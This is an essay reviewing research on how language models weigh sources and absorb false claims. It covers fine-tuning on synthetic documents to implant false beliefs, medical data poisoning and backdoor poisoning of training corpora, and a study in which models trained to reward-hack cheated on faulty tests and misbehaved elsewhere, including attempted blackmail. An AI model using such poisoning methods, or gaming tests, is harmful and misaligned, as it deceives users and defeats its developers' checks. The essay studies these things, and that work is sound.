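A model that correctly used a predictor's stated accuracy would never choose the answer suggested by a predictor described as always wrong. Gemma chose that answer 73% of the time and Qwen 79%, compared with 49% for each model without a hint. Gemma reacted about equally to every predictor. Qwen responded to the stated accuracy, and its response was nearly right when that accuracy was 95%, but it treated a guess as strong evidence.

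When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* C, the models chose C less often. But when the prompt attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", they still shifted slightly towards the hinted answer on average. If the hint appeared in a web excerpt instead, a warning not to rely on the excerpt reduced the hint's effect but didn't eliminate it.

These shifts may partly reflect obedience. People usually mention an opinion for a reason, and in some of the reasoning that Guo and colleagues examined, the model treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction. They suspect that models learn this habit from training that rewards following hints. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a tiny model equally for following an informative source and a useless one, and it learned to follow both. They don't claim that Qwen and Gemma learned the habit this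 way. Apart from the tiny model, they tested only models with two to four billion parameters because the experiments required so many runs, so larger models may do better.

There is some evidence that models can use a source's track record when it is in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues as showing that models can base their trust in peers on past interactions with them.

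### Whether a right answer would still be lucky

A model that answers from whatever source it is given is like the man who believed a party guest in a fire officer's uniform, because it would have repeated a false answer just as readily. By this standard, nearly every correct answer that o3 took from a single document in the prompt would be lucky unless someone had chosen the document well. Its correct answers owed much less to luck when it could compare *Britannica* with a worse source, because they then depended on which source was better.

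Tracking reliability in training could reduce the role of luck more widely, since a model trained on a whole library doesn't depend on happening to open the right book, though it must still give that book more weight. GPT-3 favored the more reliable source almost every time when TechNews was right three times out of four. The Pythia model's preference for the reliable source was small, and it would have learned many of the unreliable source's claims anyway.

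But in both training experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the text, so a model trained on the arson rumour could learn to discount the investigator. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could similarly mislead a model. Looking authoritative may not help her either, since apparent credibility has little effect when the false stories in a corpus are consistent.

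Her record on other fires might help, much as an expert's track record helps Goldman's novice. If the corpus contained her reports on hundreds of other fires, along with laboratory tests that confirmed them, a model could learn that she is usually right. The Pythia model followed a good source even where other text contradicted it. A model with the same tendency would accept her conclusion about the wiring, but it would also repeat her mistakes, including any she had learned from old manuals about cracked glass.

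## Experiments that train models on invented facts

A model that has learned an investigator's mistake about cracked glass may repeat it only when a user asks about cracked glass, or it may also use the mistake to blame arson for a new fire and argue back when the user objects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a false claim spreads through a model's other answers.

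For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of an invented world where the claim holds, including reasons for it and consequences of it. Language models turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, usually on one claim at a time. The web documents made the model less likely to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

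They compared this with two methods that take less computation. One stated the claim persuasively in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The other edited the parameters directly so that, for example, the model linked cakes to a different temperature. The edits did badly on almost every test, so the useful comparison is between the fine-tuned models and the prompted ones.

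### Twenty-four claims

The researchers sorted their claims by how hard they expected each one to be to implant.

| Grade | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance; 2 + 2 has different answers in different places; the Berlin Wall was a Western hoax |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane and repairs its own cracks; young children dream only in black and white |
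| Events before the end of the model's training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022; the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour |
| Events after the end of the training data | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024; the United States dropped its "Liberation Day" tariffs within days |

At least one claim in the last group, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes a real event. The claims in the egregious group also vary widely in how believable they are. One is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C), which is much easier to believe than a hoax about the Berlin Wall. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question predicted how well a claim would take hold better than these groups did,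 and explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

### Following the cake claim

A model that had only memorised the new temperature would give it when a user asked how hot the oven should be. To test for more than memorisation, Slocum and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model to write software for a smart oven and a web page with a sample recipe. They asked what heat safety rules a commercial bakery should have, without mentioning the claim. They also asked for estimates that depend on the claim less directly, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out answers it judged ambiguous.

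Slocum and colleagues found that both the fine-tuned models and the prompted ones usually used the false claims in tasks like these, though less often when the claims were egregious. Some claims also affected answers to distantly related questions. For instance, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

These results are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear, because the judge looked for details from the invented account and did not grade the reasoning. One model had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked it to estimate the tuition income of certain finance courses, it explained the demand for them by citing an invented brain study and an invented hedge fund's results. It then multiplied made-up figures for courses, students and fees. The claim had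 clearly spread to the model's answer, but it contributed little to the calculation. Fine-tuned models also mention their claim more often than other models do, even with the web documents mixed in, which could raise their scores.

### Challenges and debates

The fine-tuned models were much more likely than the prompted ones to keep their false beliefs when the researchers challenged them. When told that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles, prompted models often returned to the truth, while fine-tuned models mostly kept the false answer. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and the model that had learned the false Kansas result defended it with details from the invented account, such as high turnout in rural counties. In the real vote, 59% rejected the amendment.

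Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and told it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. One of its answers about cakes included the common advice of 350°F but still chose 450°F. Models switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

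Training implanted the egregious claims less firmly. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the mistake when asked to criticise a passage containing it. When the researchers showed the fine-tuned models the full true and false accounts side by side, the models often rejected the egregious false ones.

One explanation for these results is that the fine-tuned models were only pretending to believe the claims. To test it, Slocum and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, then put both kinds of model in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model largely dropped the subtle claims and those about past events, while the fine-tuned models held on to them much more often. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models were not simply pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating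 a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) nevertheless warns that role-play and context dependence remain concerns, as they do with any belief that researchers attribute to a model.

The fine-tuned models abandoned the invented facts most readily when a simulated web search returned the true account. But the original model abandoned the true account about as readily when the search returned the false one. Both results probably reflect a tendency to accept whatever is in the prompt, which also led o3 to use conspiracy theories in its summaries.

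### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with probes, simple classifiers that they trained to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects. For most claims, though again not the egregious ones, the probes classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false. But they gave similar results for prompted models, which abandoned their claims under pressure, so the probe results are weak evidence that a model has lastingly accepted a claim.

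In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell the implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes caught. The invented documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style instead.

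### What made the documents work

To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones and had a model revise them in different ways. Making them agree with the invented account and state its claims more directly helped a great deal, while making them look more realistic helped much less. Whether they cited famous people and institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

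Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the claim as well as the others, but were much worse at applying it elsewhere. The researchers conclude that varied documents force a model to connect the claim with the rest of what it has learned. The result could also arise because a varied collection is more likely to contain a document close to the test question, such as an oven manual.

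Another set of experiments put a notice at the top of every document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which statements were false. Both versions weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. Yet the original model easily recognised such documents as false when asked. Warning students that a story contained errors was similarly ineffective.

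The only change that blocked claims of every grade was training the model on conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend that certain false statements were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model gave its normal answers. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction in front of documents was less effective.

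### Why reliability tags had more effect than famous names

The finding about famous names is compatible with the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which a model relied somewhat more on definitions with a reliable source's tag, because the training data differed. Krasheninnikov's tags predicted whether a definition would fit other text in the corpus, so a model could use them to make better predictions. In Slocum's experiments, the invented documents all supported the same account, whether their authors were famous or unknown, so the training gave the model no reason to treat an author's standing as informative.

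The notices should have had more effect, since the original model already understood what they meant. But the documents conflicted only with what the model had learned in pretraining. Its knowledge of gravity is strong enough to compete with 40,000 documents, and a notice may decide which account it believes. It learned little about Dustin Johnson's career that could compete with them. To test authority properly, researchers would have to include both accounts in the same corpus, with respected bakers giving one temperature and anonymous websites the other, after the model had learned from other subjects which of these sources were usually right.

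### Later tests

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to treat any claim inside a special prompt tag as something it already knew. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about invented claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tag, and then tested it with new claims. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and they asked the model how high above sea level a visitor there should expect to be. On simple questions, the original model used the new claims 9% of the time without mentioning the prompt. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

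This is closer to testimony than the 40,000 documents are, because the model uses a single statement it has just received. But an answer counted as a failure if it named the prompt as its source, whereas a person who says "my doctor told me" has still learned something. The model was also easier to talk out of a claim than models trained on that claim alone.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether 25 models, each trained on a single invented claim, could tell real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts and places invented for the test. These models had become much worse at this, although their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The model trained on many claims kept most of this ability. So a large, consistent body of false text about one subject may impair a model's judgement on others.

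In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted claim affects what a model learns later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as attempting blackmail in a simulated office. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then described it favourably, even when challenged, much as Slocum's models defended their claims.

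The researchers next trained the model on coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. Its misbehaviour scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs of a model that had never seen the documents. If the model had fully absorbed the idea that cheating was harmless, learning to cheat should not have led to wider misbehaviour. Stating in the prompt during the coding training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misbehaviour from spreading.

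Another experiment trained a model on invented documents that linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The original model did not strongly connect the two. After the model trained on the documents learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that invented text at this scale can create a new association but does not easily override an old one. They used only one model and one set of coding problems, and the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour by discussing both.

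The result resembles the case of the pupil who could explain what he had read about scabs but kept his own theory of healing. Unlike him, the model could apply and defend the new idea, but its later learning still followed the old association.

### Abilities without truth

The table sets the results for invented claims against Hills's six abilities, using the cake claim where possible.

| Ability | Evidence |
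|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Models answered objections to their claims, though often vaguely |
| Explain in one's own words | Models answered open questions, even in four languages that the invented documents didn't use |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Models used their claims in software, safety advice and estimates |
| Draw the conclusion in a similar case | Slocum and colleagues did not test this separately |
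| Give the right reason for the outcome | Models repeated the reasons in the invented account, which are false |
| Give the right reason for a similar outcome | Slocum and colleagues did not test this separately |

A model can therefore explain a falsehood, draw conclusions from it and apply it. If understanding requires truth, the model doesn't understand why cakes bake best at 450°F, because the claim is false. It might still understand the invented account, as a historian can understand phlogiston theory. But the historian knows the theory is false, while the model presents the account as fact.

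One false belief does not always prevent someone from understanding a whole subject. Kvanvig's view allows errors about peripheral details, so a model that had learned the wrong oven temperature could still understand baking if it knew how heat sets batter and browns a crust. But the false law of gravity is central to its subject, so a model that relied on it could not understand gravity.

If understanding instead requires only the abilities, a model trained on consistent falsehoods could understand them as well as a baker understands real cakes. Few philosophers would accept this, because it would mean that the neighbours also understand the fire. Even Elgin defends only falsehoods that help people see how real things behave, and the false claim about a hotter oven doesn't do that.

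Whichever view is right, how well a learner explains and applies an account doesn't show whether the account is true. A person who baked a cake at 450°F would probably notice the mistake when it burned, but a model trained only on text depends on other text to contradict the mistake.

### What an invented world could show

An invented world could still show whether text alone can teach connections. Nobody has lived in such a world, so a model that learned how things work there must have learned it from the text. Researchers also know exactly what is true in it and can check which answers the documents reveal.

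The cake claim is a poor test of this because Llama already had the connections it needed. It had learned in pretraining that hotter ovens wear out faster and cause worse burns, and the documents mainly changed a number. The passengers at Paddington likewise learned only one new fact.

The claim about Roman concrete would make a better test because the mechanism is invented too. In the invented documents, the concrete absorbs methane and turns it into crystals that seal its cracks, so it grows stronger over time. Researchers could ask which of two Roman walls would be in better condition, one beside a marsh that gives off methane or one in dry hills. They could also ask what would happen to a block sealed in glass. The model could use some general knowledge about marshes and glass, but it could learn the link between methane and strength only from the invented documents.

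Such a test would be fair only if none of the documents mentioned marshes or sealed blocks. That needs checking, because the description each collection was based on included possible consequences of the claim, and the models that wrote the documents could have added others. Abreu and colleagues took a similar precaution with their invented facts.

The link between cheating and consequences is the clearest evidence so far that invented text can teach a connection, because the original model did not strongly link the two. But this link is an association between two traits, and a model could learn it without any idea why they go together. To answer the questions about concrete, the model would have to reason from a cause, which the boy in the faulty-wiring example could not do.

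## Evidence from large models trained on web text

Slocum's 40,000 documents about self-repairing Roman concrete all supported one account, whereas on the web other pages usually contradict a false claim. Nobody can read all the text in a large model's corpus, so developers need to know how much false text it takes before a model starts repeating it, and whether their tests would detect this.

### Medical misinformation in a large corpus

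Data poisoning is the planting of false or harmful text in a corpus. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated it with The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The models trained on this text were more likely to pass on medical errors than models trained on the original. Yet the poisoned models did just as well on the standard public tests for medical models.

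Such a small share can matter because the false text is concentrated on a few subjects. Suppose 0.01% of a corpus is about a certain disease, and someone replaces unrelated text amounting to 0.001% of the corpus with false claims about it. Those claims now make up 0.001 / 0.011, or 9%, of the corpus's text about the disease. If the original text about the disease had been only 0.001% of the corpus, the false claims would make up half. The amount of text about different medical subjects varies widely. When Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, words related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest.

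The tests may have missed the damage because a test that covers all of medicine has few questions on any one disease. General knowledge tests likewise missed most of the damage to the Sutradhar and Roger models trained on a single invented claim. Exam questions can also be easier than practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an experiment in which testers gave 21 models realistic cases and asked them to act as the doctor, and the models did badly. This doesn't show that false text in the corpus caused the failures, because a model trained only on good textbooks could also fail such cases.

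Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. The database can expose errors because its compilers did not rely on the web pages the model was trained on.

### Whether larger corpora dilute false text

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a larger training corpus gave models little protection against bad documents. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but nearly the same number of bad documents was enough to affect each of them. The share of bad documents needed to affect the largest model was therefore about a twentieth of the share needed for the smallest.

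These documents taught the models a backdoor, a response that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. In the pretraining experiments, the response made the model useless to whoever triggered it. Nothing else in the corpus showed the model how to respond to the cue, so adding clean text did not counteract the bad documents. Correct pages can counteract a false claim about a common medicine, and their number grows with the corpus. The share of false text therefore probably still matters for subjects that many people write about, while the absolute number of false documents may matter more for subjects that nobody else mentions.

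Even for backdoors, the number may not be constant in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), researchers added gibberish, or text that switches between languages, to the training text of several models and compared each with a model of the same design trained for just as long on clean text. A model's sensitivity to the bad text depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed. Neither experiment used false claims about the world, so neither shows how many false pages would mislead a model about medicine.

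### An invented eye disease

Chatbots have repeated claims about at least one subject that nobody had written about before. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The team published blog posts about it in March and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in late April and early May. Careful readers would have known that the preprints were a joke. The team gave the lead author a name that translates roughly as "lying loser", wrote that the entire paper was made up, and thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy in the acknowledgements.

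In The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), the physician Milton Lum reports that Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania a rare condition on 13 April 2024, and that Perplexity, a search service built on language models, put its frequency at one person in 90,000 on 27 April. Google's Gemini blamed blue light and advised seeing an eye specialist. Lum points out that the name should have made doctors suspicious, because "mania" is a term from psychiatry. A doctor could use this clue without knowing anything about the authors, much as Khalifa's Mira can judge an explanation without knowing who is a real fire officer.

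Some of these answers are less damning than others. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some were responses to questions about bixonimania by name, while others were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. So the models had kept what they learned about real diseases and turned to the invented one only after better answers had been excluded. This fits the finding that models absorb invented claims most easily where they have little competing knowledge.

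Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text from the web gets into models through their training data. But Copilot answered about four weeks after the first blog post, before either preprint had appeared. Developers normally take much longer than that to train and release a model, so Copilot probably found the blog posts through a live search or made up a plausible answer from the name in the question. Chatbots that answered later could have learned about the disease in training, from a search, or both. Osmanovic Thunström mentions that the systems also take in information from the internet in real time.

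People made the same mistake. A paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Until the journal retracted it in 2026, a chatbot that searched the web could find what looked like a second source, but the paper wasn't independent evidence because it relied on the preprint. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers.

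Chatbots may also create such false agreement among themselves. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes simulations in which models drew on pages that other models had written from earlier answers, and became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations. Graphite, which ran the simulations, advises businesses on how to appear in AI search results, so someone without a stake in the result should repeat them. The mechanism is still plausible, because each new page looks like another source even though it adds no evidence.

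### Falsehoods that many people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, covering 38 subjects that include health, law, finance and politics. The paper tested several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

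On most other tests at the time, larger models did better. Lin and colleagues think larger models should do worse when false answers come from the training text, because they imitate that text more closely, including its misconceptions. Coherent errors should produce this result, which is the best evidence that the pattern in Krestnikov's small models also occurs in models trained on ordinary text. The test was not well controlled, since nobody counted how many pages in the corpora repeated each misconception and how many corrected it.

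Lin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning models towards a goal other than imitating web text would improve their truthfulness more than making them larger. Developers have since done both. On the 2026 benchmark in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones. In 2021, larger models tended to do worse, though on a different test, TruthfulQA. A high TruthfulQA score would be weaker evidence of truthfulness today, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and are probably in newer training corpora.

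### Research problems in mathematics

Models that learned much of what they know from web text can now solve problems that would take a specialist days. FrontierMath is a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 43 problems, two of which are public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a September article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

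OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and their solutions, but this can't explain the score. Before the current version, Epoch withheld 20 of the 48 private problems from OpenAI, and a model that missed only one problem must have solved nearly all the withheld ones that remain. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, also showed no sign of an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that chance could explain.

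The problems are new, so solving them is good evidence that a model can draw the right conclusion in an unfamiliar case, the fourth ability on Hills's list. It is weaker evidence that the model can explain why the answer is right, because Epoch's program checks only the answer. A stricter test uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% of them, about two, and the other four systems solved none. No text contained the solutions to those two problems, so Astra can't have copied them.

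### Why Astra's success doesn't show that mixed text is enough

Developers filter web text before training a model on it, so the model does not sort truth from error unaided. They commonly remove duplicates and spam, and many use a classifier to favour pages that resemble textbooks and reference works. People have therefore already made many of the choices that a novice faced with conflicting experts has to make alone. Similarly, a student who learns from a good reading list owes part of her success to whoever compiled it. Such filters detect the quality of a page more easily than its truth, so a well-written falsehood can still get through.

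Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, and mathematics has more of those than almost any other subject. If a model had learned Krestnikov's false rule, which multiplies only the first term in a bracket, its answers would repeatedly fail the check in this later training until it stopped using the rule. A corpus in which every page followed the rule could not have corrected the model in that way. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

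Astra's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how well models understand subjects in which no program can check the answer. A program can test whether an equation has a certain solution, but not whether a particular house burned down because of faulty wiring or arson. For a question like that, a model depends much more on which accounts were in its training data and how often people repeated them.

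### What watching chatbots can't separate

The same chatbot answer can have several origins. The table shows what the corpus, the filtering, the later training and the tools plausibly contributed to three of the results above.

| What people see | Corpus | Filtering | Later training | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot describes bixonimania | It contained the blog posts or preprints | The filter let them through | Training favoured a confident answer over "I don't know" | A search found the posts |
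| A chatbot rejects a popular myth | It contained many corrections | The filter removed pages that repeated the myth | People rewarded truthful answers | A search found a page debunking the myth |
| Astra solves a Tier 4 problem | It contained the relevant theorems | The filter kept papers and textbooks | The model practised on problems with checkable answers | The model ran calculations in Python |

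Epoch AI's standard test lets models run Python code, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes earlier runs in which they could also search the web for mathematical papers. Epoch considers this fair because the problems aren't public. It is a fair test of what a system can do, but these tools make the results harder to use as evidence of what the model learned from its training text.

Outsiders can separate some of these factors by asking a chatbot the same question with search turned off, and by comparing the date of a false claim with the model's training cutoff, as the timing of Copilot's answer shows. Separating the effects of the corpus from those of filtering and later training is much harder. Alber and colleagues could attribute the medical errors to the planted text because they trained otherwise similar models with and without it. Doing the same for a model like Astra would mean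 training it at least twice, once on filtered text and once on unfiltered text, and testing both versions before any practice on checkable tasks. Only a few companies could afford that, and they have little commercial reason to train the worse version.
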